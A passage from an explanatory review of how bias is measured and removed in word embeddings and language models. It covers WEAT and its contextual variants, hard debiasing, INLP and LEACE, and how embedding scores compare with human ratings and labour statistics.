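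No such check exists for race or gender, because nobody knows the true strength of a model's association between a set of names and unpleasant words. Whitening may have lowered the race scores by weakening a direction that tracks word frequency. That would be an improvement, since rare names tend to fall near unpleasant words regardless of what people write about those who have them. But whitening also shrinks a social distinction if it is one of the main ways in which words vary. Ono and colleagues do not establish why the scores fell.

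Whitening also amplifies the directions in which vectors vary least, and some of those may contain mostly noise. The constant of 0.001 limits this, but its effect is larger in a model whose vectors are short. Ono and colleagues did not test other values or other reference texts, and they compared only raw and fully whitened vectors. Subtracting the average vector would by itself remove most of a high mean cosine, so a comparison with that step alone would show how much the rest of the procedure contributes.

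They recommend publishing raw and whitened scores side by side. When the two disagree and the whitened vectors don't match human judgements any better, the sign or size of the association is uncertain.

### Words without a single vector

In a language model such as BERT, a word's vector depends on the sentence it appears in. The model also produces a new version of the vector at each of its processing steps, called *layers*. The analyst therefore has to choose the sentences and the layer before calculating any score.

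The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which May and colleagues introduced in 2019, puts each word into simple templates such as "This is a nurse" and runs WEAT on vectors for the whole sentences. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, describe these templates as semantically neutral, which is an assumption that WEAT alone does not need. A template that is neutral for a job title may be odd for a first name, and the sentence vector also represents the other words. For this reason, Tan and Celis (2019) proposed using the word's own vector from within the sentence.

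In 2021, Guo and Caliskan introduced the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which uses many real contexts for each word. It treats context as a *random effect*, meaning that the size of the association varies between sets of contexts around an overall average. If four samples of contexts give effect sizes of 1.2, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.4, the average is 0.4, but the association is strong in the first sample and reversed in the last. A single set of templates could not show this variation.

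Other researchers average the vectors first and calculate one score. Ono and colleagues sampled up to 20 Wikipedia sentences for each word and averaged the word's vectors from those sentences. Models often split a rare word into several pieces, so the researchers first averaged the vectors of the pieces. They chose 20 because Bommasani and colleagues found in 2020 that bias results were fairly stable with 20, 50 or 100 contexts.

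The average can be used like a static vector, so every static measure applies unchanged. However, the average reflects how the word is used in the sampled text. Sampling novels instead of job advertisements could give *nurse* a different score in the same model.

Averaging can also make anisotropy worse. If the effects of individual contexts are independent, averaging over 20 contexts reduces the spread of those effects by a factor of about 4.5 but leaves any component common to all vectors unchanged, so the averaged vectors are more alike than the original ones. For language models, Ono and colleagues estimated the whitening from sentences, not from averaged word vectors, so the word vectors in their tests may not vary equally in all directions even after whitening.

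Most of these studies follow earlier work in using the final layer, where anisotropy can be severe. According to Ono and colleagues, Ethayarajh found in 2019 that average cosines approach 1 in the upper layers of some models. The choice of layer can also determine what the score measures. Klein and colleagues note that lower layers tend to represent surface features such as word endings, while higher layers represent more of the meaning. They suggest comparing layers to separate grammatical gender from stereotypes, but they used only the final layer themselves.

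### Does a pronoun change a plumber's gender score?

Because a contextual vector depends on the sentence, "she is a plumber" could in principle give *plumber* a female score. Klein and colleagues tested this with the gender direction they had trained on their Dutch version of BERT. They generated 5,148 sentences of the form "the woman is a plumber", projected the profession's vector onto the direction, and checked whether its sign matched the gender of the subject. They counted a profession as stereotypically female if more than half of its workers in the Netherlands were women.

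The sign matched in 82.5 per cent of stereotypical sentences and 43.7 per cent of the others. The form of the job title made a large difference. In Dutch, a female nurse can be a *verpleegster*, which has a feminine ending, or a *verpleger*, the historically male form that people now use for anyone. For women in stereotypically male jobs, the score was female 83 per cent of the time when the title had a feminine ending and 9 per cent of the time when it did not.

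Klein and colleagues report these figures as accuracies. For job titles without a feminine ending, one can convert the accuracies into the share of sentences in which the profession got a female score.

| Profession | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 7% | 9% |
| Mostly women | 60% | 60% |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman made almost no difference. This supports the conclusion that the profession's vector mostly keeps its usual gender association, whatever the subject's gender. The subject may still affect the vector, because a score that moves from strongly male to slightly male counts as unchanged. Reporting the average difference between the two versions of each sentence would show whether it does.

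The result is also weak evidence about what the model could do with the sentence, because BERT has a separate vector for *woman*, and a later step could read the gender from there. The model was small by current standards and was trained on about 26 million words from 508 books, so larger models may behave differently.

Klein and colleagues keep most of the static measures' assumptions but drop the assumption that a word has one score. They still use seed words to define gender as a single line with two ends, and zero still separates male from female, although they leave out the classifier's constant term.

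### Comparing concepts instead of words

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, compare concepts instead of words. Their method, BiasLens, measures whether a target concept such as "doctor" is closer to one of two reference concepts, such as "male" and "female". It builds a vector for each concept in three steps.

1. **Find a direction.** GPT-4o, another language model, writes 150 short sentences about the concept. In each layer of the model under study, a classifier learns to distinguish these from 150 random sentences from the web. As with the Dutch gender direction, the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept.
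2. **Push the model along it.** The model processes a short prompt such as "Identified as". In every layer, the program adds the concept's direction to the model's internal vector until the classifier is 99.9 per cent sure that the concept is present.
3. **Measure the change.** A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a dense vector as a long list of mostly inactive features, processes the final layer's vector before and after the push. Gao and colleagues scale both lists to length 1 and subtract one from the other.

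The bias score is then

| cos(target, first reference) − cos(target, second reference) |

This is the absolute value of WEAT's score for one word, with one attribute on each side. BiasLens therefore keeps the assumptions that a concept has a direction, that cosine measures association, and that a neutral concept is equally close to both references. It replaces lists of seed words with sentences generated by GPT-4o, whose stereotypes may affect the sentences despite instructions to avoid stereotypes.

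Those sentences create a problem similar to that of a common component. They differ from random web text in style as well as topic, so part of every concept's direction may represent the style of GPT-4o's text. This part would raise all the cosines and, like any common component, would cancel in the score only under restrictive conditions. Classifiers that had learned only to recognise the style could also reach the average accuracy of over 99 per cent that Gao and colleagues cite as evidence that the directions are meaningful.

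Taking the absolute value also discards the direction of the bias. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, "surgery" scored 0.113 for public against private insurance. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a closer link between surgery and insured patients, but the score can't show which kind of insurance is closer. "Pain" scored 0.117 for male against female and 0.0008 for white against black. Without a baseline from unrelated concepts, it is hard to tell whether 0.117 is large.

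Each score also depends on a single prompt, and the prompts differed between models. Gao and colleagues suggest averaging over several prompts. They compared BiasLens with measures of the models' behaviour on reviews. The correlations ranged from −0.94 to 1.00, and the comparison used only six target concepts, such as food and music.

### Comparing two versions of a model

*Fine-tuning* (further training on new data) can change a model's biases, but it also changes the geometry of its vectors. A SEAT score that falls from 0.10 to 0.05 may reflect either change. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* by describing each sentence in terms of its similarity to other sentences.

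They choose 1,000 *anchor* sentences and calculate a sentence's cosine with each. The list of 1,000 cosines is the sentence's *relative representation*. Both models process the same anchors, so each position in the list refers to the same anchor in both. A group's score B is the average distance from sentences about the group to negative sentences, such as "This person is unreliable", minus the average distance to positive ones. The *representational bias shift*, ΔB, is the score after fine-tuning minus the score before.

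Suppose that, with two anchors, a sentence about a group is at (0.8, 0.2), a positive sentence is at (0.9, 0.3) and a negative one is at (0.5, 0.6). The group sentence is 0.14 from the positive sentence and 0.50 from the negative one, and subtracting the first distance from the second gives a B of 0.36. If fine-tuning moves the group sentence to (0.7, 0.4) and leaves the others in place, the distances become 0.22 and 0.28, B falls to 0.06 and ΔB is −0.30. Jeliński and colleagues count this move toward the negative sentence as an increase in bias.

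This is essentially the relative norm distance of Garg and colleagues, applied to lists of cosines. Using distances also avoids one effect of anisotropy. If fine-tuning raised every cosine by 0.2, all the lists would shift together and the distances between them would not change.

But anisotropy also compresses differences. If fine-tuning halved all the distances without changing any group's relative position, a B of 0.30 would become 0.15, and the ΔB of −0.15 would count as increased bias. One way to correct for this would be to divide B by the typical distance between sentences in each model.

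Jeliński and colleagues tested the method on versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmless data and another on harmful data, then blended the two copies' parameters in five proportions to create intermediate versions. ΔB correlated significantly with changes in the bias of the models' answers in 15 of 18 settings. The correlation was weakest in Gemma. For Llama on one benchmark, they also measured how well each method separated models with increased bias from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ΔB scored 0.96 and SEAT scored 0.78. Replacing distances with cosines between the lists reduced ΔB's score to 0.78, so the improvement depends on the distances as well as the anchors.

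The method works for whole models but doesn't reliably identify which groups are affected. Part of the shift may also reflect how readily a model refuses to answer.

Relative representations use SEAT's templates, its contrast between positive and negative sentences, and its assumption that closeness means association. However, they do not treat zero as neutral. A ΔB of zero shows only that the model's associations are the same as before fine-tuning, and the original model may already have been biased.

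## Bias that remains when the projection is zero

Researchers also use the bias direction to change word vectors. If *nurse* leans female because its vector has a component along the gender direction, subtracting that component removes the lean. Bolukbasi and colleagues used this idea in a correction called *hard debiasing*.

### Neutralise, then equalise

The first step, *neutralise*, subtracts from each neutral word w its component along the gender direction g and scales the result back to length 1:

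w becomes ( w − (w · g)g ) / |w − (w · g)g|

The second step, *equalise*, changes gendered pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that they differ only in gender. Write μ for the average of the two vectors and ν for μ without its component along g. The two words become

ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

with the plus sign for the word nearer the female end.

In a three-dimensional example, the gender direction g is (1, 0, 0), *babysit* is at (0.36, 0.48, 0.8), *grandmother* is at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *grandfather* is at (−0.28, 0.96, 0). *Babysit* has a cosine of 0.60 with *grandmother* and 0.36 with *grandfather*. Neutralising moves *babysit* to (0, 0.51, 0.86), where its projection on g is zero but it is closer to *grandfather* (0.49) than to *grandmother* (0.41). Equalising then moves *grandmother* to (0.47, 0.88, 0) and *grandfather* to (−0.47, 0.88, 0), and both cosines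 become 0.45.

After the first step, every neutral word has a cosine of zero with g. Direct bias is the average size of those cosines, so it is zero whatever the vectors were like before. A score of zero is evidence that the program ran correctly, but not that it removed gender bias in any wider sense.

Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered other evidence. Crowd workers judged 19 per cent of the top 150 analogies for *she* and *he* to be stereotyped before hard debiasing, and 6 per cent afterwards. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from *nurse* to *physician*.

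Much of this improvement also follows from the algebra. Once *she* and *he* differ only along g, the difference between any two neutral words is perpendicular to *she* minus *he*, so every such pair scores zero in the analogy generator. Any stereotyped analogy with a positive score must therefore include a word that the method did not neutralise. In the standard analogy formula, the two gender terms cancel for every neutral word, so the best neutral answer is the neutral word most similar to *doctor*.

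The result therefore depends heavily on which words are excluded from the subtraction. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the published list of gender-specific words included *wolf_cub* and *Au_Lait* but not *godfather*. When they used this list on their own vectors, 80.0 per cent of the strongly gendered stereotyped analogies remained, compared with 16.5 per cent of the appropriate ones. When they chose the words by a different rule and kept the same subtraction, 36.7 per cent of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9 per cent of the appropriate ones remained.

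### Recovering the former lean

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether words that had the same gender bias before debiasing still have similar vectors afterward. They examined the hard-debiased Google News vectors and GN-GloVe, which Zhao and colleagues had trained to concentrate gender information in the last coordinate of each vector so that users could drop that coordinate. They compared these with the original Google News vectors and with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same corpus as GN-GloVe.

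They removed words that are gendered by definition, which left 26,189 words for the Google News vectors and 47,698 for GloVe. They then ranked the rest by their projection onto *he* minus *she* in the *original* vectors and ran three kinds of test.

1. **Clustering.** They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words and had k-means, a standard algorithm, sort the debiased vectors into two groups without any gender labels. They then checked how well the groups matched the words' former leans.
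2. **Neighbours.** For each word they counted the share of its nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male, and correlated this share with the word's own original projection.
3. **Classification.** They took the 2,500 most extreme words on each side and trained a support vector machine with a curved boundary on 1,000 of them. The classifier then predicted the former lean of the other 4,000.

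| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | GloVe, ordinary | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classification accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent on the clustering and classification tests. Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three WEAT tests with male and female first names in place of words like *she* and *brother*, which the debiasing had handled well. Both embeddings still associated male names with careers, mathematics and science. The weakest result, for science in the hard-debiased vectors, had a p-value of 0.0467. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the methods were "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it".

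In *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. Hard debiasing reduced the average absolute projection from 0.0375 to 0.0007, but clustering was still 80.5 per cent accurate and classification 90.7 per cent. The WEAT effect size fell only from 1.91 to 1.69 for careers and family, but from 0.99 to −0.10 for science and the arts.

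James and Alvarez-Melis (2019), in *Probabilistic Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings*, used fastText vectors and a version of the neighbour measure that counts only neighbours among the 1,000 most gendered words. A score of 0.5 means equal numbers of male-leaning and female-leaning neighbours. Subtracting the gender component reduced the average RIPA from 2.895 to 0.096, but the gap between the neighbour score and 0.5 went from 0.323 to 0.328. Their own method, which adjusts the vectors partly to balance each word's neighbours, reduced the gap to 0.034. This result has the same weakness as a direct bias of zero, because the method targets what the neighbour score measures.

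Setting the projection to zero can hardly change which words are neighbours, because gender components contribute little to the similarity between words. Occupations in the Google News vectors have an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction. If two words both have a cosine of 0.08 with it, their gender components contribute 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, to their similarity. The persistence of neighbours is therefore less informative than the finding that the rest of a word's vector predicts which gender the word used to lean toward.

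### Stereotype or topic?

Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that their theorem covers only the listed seed pairs, so the clusters may remain because the list was short.

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed the difference vectors of all ten usual gender pairs from GloVe, and a linear classifier could still identify which way a word had leaned with 80.7 per cent accuracy. When they instead removed directions learned from thousands of labelled words over ten rounds, accuracy fell to 54.4 per cent. The theorem still holds, but making words neutral toward ten pairs leaves a great deal of information about which way they used to lean.

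Another reply is that some of this information concerns topics. The most male-leaning words in Gonen and Goldberg's Google News list included *rookie*, *training_camp* and *journeyman*, and the most female-leaning included *petite*, *bra* and *breastfeeding*. A good embedding should put sports words together and clothing words together. Bolukbasi and colleagues aimed to keep the associations among words for fashion or football, and they gave *mathematician* and *geometry* as two male-leaning words that are similar for reasons unrelated to gender. Ravfogel and colleagues make the same point about the neighbour measure, where *chemist* may count as male because it is close to words for other scientific professions that leaned male before debiasing.

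But topic and stereotype are hard to separate, because the stereotype is partly about topics. If writers associate science with men, *chemist* can be associated with men by being close to scientific words. Gonen and Goldberg give the example that *nurse* stays close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. *Caregiver* is related to *nurse* in meaning, but *receptionist* is much less so.

The profession results are slightly more informative because professions are more alike in topic than the vocabulary as a whole. In the Google News vectors, the squared neighbour correlation for professions fell from 0.56 to 0.37, so hard debiasing removed about a third of the shared variance. In the GloVe comparison, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

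It would help more to repeat the test with an unrelated direction as a control. For example, one could pick the 500 words at each end of *city* minus *village*, remove that direction and cluster the words again. If the clusters survive equally well, the 92.5 per cent mostly reflects how embeddings group words by topic. Gonen and Goldberg compared the vectors before and after debiasing but did not run this control.

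### Removing everything a linear classifier can find

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which can be used if removing one direction is not enough. It keeps removing directions until a classifier fails.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as a word's gender lean.
2. Project all the vectors onto the classifier's *nullspace*, the set of directions it ignores. This removes everything the classifier used.
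3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

Ravfogel et al. (2020) ran 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection on GloVe vectors, using 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning words from female-leaning ones fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent. K-means clusters no longer matched the words' former leans, and the three WEAT tests that used people's names to represent gender were no longer significant. But a small neural network still recovered the lean with 85.0 per cent accuracy, and the neighbour correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. A support vector machine with a curved boundary, the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one classifier's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone.

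Many rounds of projection may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) subtracts only the component along the difference between the average male-leaning vector and the average female-leaning one. With a third class of neutral words, this takes two projections. A linear classifier then scored 34.1 per cent, about the same as guessing among three classes. A nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6 per cent, and the neighbour correlation was 0.745, both close to the INLP results.

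INLP produced lower WEAT scores than the simpler method in two of three tests. In the test for careers and family, the score was 0.008 with INLP and 0.173 with the simpler method. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by following their own projection with random projections. The extra reduction in WEAT therefore doesn't show that INLP removed more gender information.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why a single projection can be enough. It proves that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all the classes have the same average vector. If male-leaning and female-leaning words have the same average vector, any linear score also has the same average in both classes. When the loss is convex, as in logistic regression, variation around that average can only add to the expected loss, so the best linear predictor ignores the vector.

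The method of the same name, *least-squares concept erasure*, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

where m is the average of all the vectors, W whitens them, P keeps only the part along the difference between the class averages, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. In a test on 18 parts of speech in BERT, this removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a classifier able to beat guessing.

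Bias can remain even when the guarantee holds. For example, male-leaning words could sit in clumps at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and female-leaning words at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers in each clump. Both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing and logistic regression learns nothing. But multiplying a word's two coordinates always reveals its lean, and all of its nearest neighbours share that lean. A line that cuts off one corner even classifies three of the four clumps correctly. The guarantee concerns a predictor's average penalty, so a linear rule can still beat chance on accuracy.

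The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the method. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear classifier fitted to those same data must perform at chance, so its failure is not evidence about new data. Direct bias has a less general form of the same problem.

Their main result, which they tested on images, makes the dispute about topics more precise. To apply it to words, suppose that sports words make up a larger share of male-leaning words than of female-leaning words, and that within each topic the two groups have the same average vector. Each group's overall average is then a weighted average of the topic averages, with more weight on sport for the male-leaning words. The overall averages can be equal only if sports words and other words also have the same average. A method that makes the overall averages equal must therefore either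 erase the average difference between sports words and other words or leave a difference between male-leaning and female-leaning words within a topic.

He and colleagues found the second outcome in chest X-rays, where a chest tube is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

Some methods also target nonlinear information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifier with a neural network and uses the network's gradients to move each vector toward a point where the network cannot distinguish the groups. A different network may still distinguish them. *LEACE* reports that earlier methods that defended against one family of curved boundaries did not protect well against others. It conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the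 vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

### Whether a system uses what a classifier can recover

A classifier that recovers a word's original bias was trained to do so on a thousand labelled examples. A translation system or a search engine has no such labels and might not use the same information.

*LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting missing words. The effect was mild up to layer 8 and greatest in layer 11, so the model depended on this information most in a later layer than those where linear classifiers identify parts of speech best.

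Gonen and Goldberg worry that systems could learn to use the remaining bias. A program trained on past hiring decisions could learn to penalize one stereotypically female word and extend the penalty to similar words, without ever using *she* or *he*. Their results show that the debiased vectors make this possible. Whether it happens depends on the training data and the task, which none of their tests involve.

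### Removing components one at a time

Kresin and colleagues removed the principal components of the gender pair differences from GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors, first cumulatively and then individually. Direct bias fell almost to zero once they removed the first component, and later components made little difference. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose as they removed more components, and removing any single component had little effect. They conclude that direct bias lies in one direction, while the associations WEAT measures are spread over many.

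Both scores are projections onto a single direction, but the directions generally differ. Direct bias uses the first principal component, or a direction very close to it, while WEAT uses the difference between the average attribute vectors. WEAT's numerator is the dot product of this attribute difference and the target difference, so each component contributes one product to the total.

Suppose the target difference is (0.1, −0.2, 0.2) and the attribute difference is (0.2, 0.2, 0.5), with the principal components as axes. Multiplying them coordinate by coordinate gives 0.02, −0.04 and 0.10.

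| Components removed | WEAT numerator | Projection of the target difference onto the first component |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| First | 0.06 | 0 |
| First two | 0.10 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

The numerator rises at the second removal because that component had been offsetting the others. (Real scores also change because cosines divide by the vectors' new lengths.)

The association in this example is spread over three components only because of the choice of axes. Removing the single direction defined by the attribute difference would reduce the numerator to zero. The irregular WEAT results therefore show that the WEAT direction differs from the principal components, not that the association has many dimensions. However, different attribute words would give a different direction, so removing one direction would leave associations along the others.

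Kresin and colleagues also found that each removal moved the vectors further from their original positions. This had to happen, because the removed components are at right angles to each other, so each removal can only add to the distance. The overall decline in how many nearest neighbours each word kept is better evidence of damage, because the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

### What a zero score supports

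In an unmodified embedding, a score of zero for *engineer* is informative because the word could have been closer to either side of the seed list but is equally similar to both. Neutralising subtracts the component that the score measures, so a zero afterwards only confirms that the subtraction was done.

In both cases, the statement covers only one word, one direction and the seed words behind it, not other gender pairs or the word's neighbours. To claim that a method removed more than its target direction, an analyst has to test something the method did not use, such as held-out seed pairs or a nonlinear classifier tested on new words. Those tests need a comparison with an unrelated direction, because a word's topic alone can be enough to recover its former lean.

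## Agreement with human judgements and social statistics

Bolukbasi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.81 between occupation scores in word2vec and GloVe vectors, and Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 for another list of occupations. These correlations show that the scores are reproducible, but not that they track anything outside the vectors. To test that, researchers have compared the scores with people's ratings, psychological tests and official statistics.

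### Scores for individual words

Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten US crowd workers whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The researchers asked about stereotypes rather than the workers' own associations because stereotypes vary less from person to person and people may be more comfortable describing them. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) used a much longer list of 4,671 English words that people had rated from very feminine to very masculine, and scored the words with fastText vectors trained on film and television subtitles and on Wikipedia.

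Caliskan and colleagues divided a word's WEAT score, with eight female and eight male terms as attributes, by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all 16 terms. They compared the resulting scores for 50 occupations with official figures for the percentage of women among US workers in each occupation in 2015. They also compared the scores for 50 unisex names with 1990 census data.

Garg and colleagues compared the Google News vectors with the same kind of labour statistics and with the crowd ratings from Bolukbasi and colleagues. For historical text, they used 230 adjectives, such as *headstrong* and *fickle*, that people had rated in 1977 and 1990 for their association with men or women. The table gives their r² values as correlations.

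| Study | Compared with | Words | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Crowd ratings of stereotypes | Occupations | 0.51 (rank) |
| Garg and colleagues | The same crowd ratings | 44 occupations | 0.81 |
| Lewis and Lupyan | Ratings of femininity | 4,671 words | 0.63 (subtitles), 0.59 (Wikipedia) |
| Garg and colleagues | Ratings from 1977 and 1990 | 230 adjectives | At least 0.31 |
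| Caliskan and colleagues | Women's share of workers | 50 occupations | 0.90 |
| Garg and colleagues | Women's share of workers | About 66 occupations | 0.71 |
| Caliskan and colleagues | Women's share of people with the name | 50 names | 0.84 |

All of these correlations are positive and very unlikely to be due to chance, but their size depends heavily on the details of the method. The first two rows use the same ratings and vectors, but Garg and colleagues used fewer occupations and 20 words for each gender, while Bolukbasi and colleagues used only *she* and *he*.

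The contrast is even larger for the labour statistics. In an earlier draft, Garg and colleagues repeated their comparison with GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl, the type that gave Caliskan and colleagues their correlation of 0.90. Their r² was 0.127, a correlation of 0.36, and with GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia it was 0.29. The two teams used different formulas and occupations. Caliskan and colleagues' list includes many jobs dominated by one gender, such as *hygienist*, *hairdresser*, *plumber* and *electrician*, and they dropped occupations they could not reduce to a single word. Nobody has established which difference matters most, so 0.90 is better read as the result for one list than as the accuracy of the method.

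Results for ethnicity are weaker. Garg and colleagues represented ethnic groups by surnames and compared each occupation's score with the group's share of its workers in 2010. The correlation was 0.53 for Hispanic Americans and 0.25 for Asian Americans.

### Accurate description or stereotype?

If writers mentioned female and male nurses in proportion to their numbers, *nurse* would lean female even if no one held a stereotype. One would therefore expect accurate reporting to produce a correlation with the labour force. Stereotypes would be expected to produce one too, since people's beliefs about occupations partly follow the facts.

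Names are a simpler case because usage determines whether *Leslie* is a woman's name. The correlation of 0.84 therefore shows that vectors can reflect a fact about the world. Caliskan and colleagues call such associations "veridical".

Separating the two explanations for occupations requires cases where the stereotype and the facts differ. Garg and colleagues used the labour statistics to predict both the embedding scores and the crowd ratings, then correlated the residuals. If the embedding reflected only who does each job, the residuals should be uncorrelated. The published correlation is 0.811, while the draft, which expressed women's share as log odds, reported 0.65. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the other published results, because it would require the crowd ratings and labour statistics to correlate at either about 0.38 or about 0.96. But even 0.65 is a strong association.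 When Garg and colleagues predicted the embedding scores from both variables in the draft, the crowd ratings remained significant and women's share of workers did not.

This is good evidence that the scores contain something beyond employment figures, and that people perceive it too. It is weaker evidence that the scores otherwise contain only stereotype. The crowd workers rated the same word that the embedding represents, whereas the statistics cover a census category that someone matched to the word by hand. The embedding could therefore agree better with the ratings partly because both are about the same word.

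The residuals for individual words also need careful interpretation. In the draft, *nurse*, *housekeeper* and *librarian* leaned further toward women than their employment figures predicted, as a stereotype would suggest, but so did *sailor* and *judge*. *Secretary* leaned furthest toward men relative to its employment figure, probably because news articles often use it for members of a government.

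In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) use projections to study shared cultural associations, so people's ratings are the relevant standard whether or not the associations are accurate. They collected ratings from 0 to 100 for 59 items on gender, race and class, and report that projections onto the corresponding directions reflect widely shared associations. An analyst who wants to know what work women do needs labour statistics instead.

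### A century of American text

Garg and colleagues also used nine embeddings, each trained on books and other American English text from one decade between 1910 and 1990. In every decade, occupations' scores correlated significantly with women's share of their workers (r² ≥ 0.123). The average score also moved closer to women as women's average share of these occupations rose.

The averages agree much more closely than the values for individual words. The r² for individual words was 0.236 with all decades combined. Knowing an occupation's score therefore reduces the typical error in guessing women's share by only about 13 per cent (√(1 − 0.236) is 0.87). Averaging cancels much of this error. If the errors for 60 occupations are independent, the typical error of their average is about an eighth of that for a single occupation.

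The lists of the ten occupations closest to women in each decade show the noise. *Nurse* came first every time, but *dentist* was on the list in seven of the nine decades and *sailor* in three, although both jobs were overwhelmingly male for most of the century. *Mechanic* was on the list for the 1920s. Garg and colleagues warn against dwelling on individual words. They note that *hysterical* fell from the five adjectives closest to women in 1920 to outside the top 100 in 1990, which fits the word's history, but that it is still more strongly associated with women than *emotional* is in the Google News vectors.

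Two averages can also easily agree over time by accident. Women's share of these occupations rose through most of the century, so any score with an upward trend would correlate with it. A better test is whether the words that changed most in society also changed most in the embeddings. Garg and colleagues were able to test this for stereotypes about Chinese people, using surveys of Princeton students from 1933 and 1969. Changes in the students' answers predicted changes in the embedding scores with an r² of 0.472 (p = 0.014). This is the most direct evidence that the scores can track change, but it comes from at most 15 adjectives and one university.

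Garg and colleagues argue that a given score corresponds to about the same percentage of women in any decade. Their draft fits a separate regression for each decade, and the slope falls from 47 in 1910 to 22 in 1990, with standard errors of 10 and 8. If the lines pass through the origin, as the draft says they roughly do, a score of −0.05 would correspond to about 9 per cent women in 1910 and 25 per cent in 1990. The difference between the slopes is only just significant, so the relationship may still be stable, but these regressions do not establish that.

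The zero point is uncertain too. According to the published paper, even occupations with equal numbers of women and men were closer to the male words in every decade. Garg and colleagues call this an additional bias against women. It may be, but a difference in length between the two groups' average vectors can also shift the zero of a distance score. They also estimate that adjectives for competence, such as *intelligent* and *logical*, would become equally associated with women and men soon after 2020. That date depends on where zero is and on the trend of 0.005 per decade staying linear.

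### Comparing languages

Lewis and Lupyan compared languages instead of decades. They translated the words of a career–family test into 25 languages and calculated how strongly each language associated men with careers and women with family. They compared these associations with the results of 657,335 people in 39 countries who had taken an IAT on the same stereotype.

The correlation was 0.48 for vectors trained on Wikipedia and 0.50 for those trained on subtitles, which covered 20 languages. Each language counts as one observation despite the huge number of participants, so the 95 per cent intervals are wide (0.11 to 0.74 for Wikipedia). The true uncertainty is larger still, because related languages with a shared history, such as Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, are not fully independent observations.

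People's stated views on men, women and careers did not correlate significantly with the scores from either set of vectors. The percentage of women among science and engineering graduates correlated with the subtitle scores (−0.55) but not with the Wikipedia scores (−0.19). The median age of a country's population correlated with the IAT results at 0.61, more strongly than either language measure did. Lewis and Lupyan say their correlations can't show whether language shapes stereotypes, reflects them, or changes along with something else.

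They also ran a preregistered test of whether, across 31 IATs, differences between British and American English predicted differences between British and American participants. The simple correlation was only 0.3, though the relationship was significant in a regression. This result deserves more weight than its size suggests, because they committed to the hypothesis before looking at the data and the tests covered many topics besides gender.

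Wealth complicates such comparisons. Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, measured associations of men with careers, mathematics and science in text from more than 70 countries. The combined score correlated with national income at 0.54 and with individualism at 0.67. It was also higher in countries that rank as more equal on an index of women's education, health, economic opportunities and political power. Using the score to measure women's disadvantage would therefore rank many countries in the wrong order.

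Napp suggests that people in rich, individualistic countries may consider women and men equal but different, and see their choices as expressions of personal preference. Vector quality could also contribute. Richer countries produce more online text, and vectors trained on little text are noisier, which can hide a real association. Napp acknowledges this concern and found the same pattern among the largest contributors to Wikipedia, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The choice of corpus also matters, since the combined scores from Wikipedia and Common Crawl had a correlation of only 0.59.

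### Many word lists and many statistics

Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, show how hard it is to interpret a large number of correlations. They trained separate word2vec vectors for 99 countries, the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., using English-language tweets sent from each place in 2018. They projected lists of words on themes such as government, illness and childcare onto a direction from male to female words, and compared the average for each place with statistics on gender gaps.

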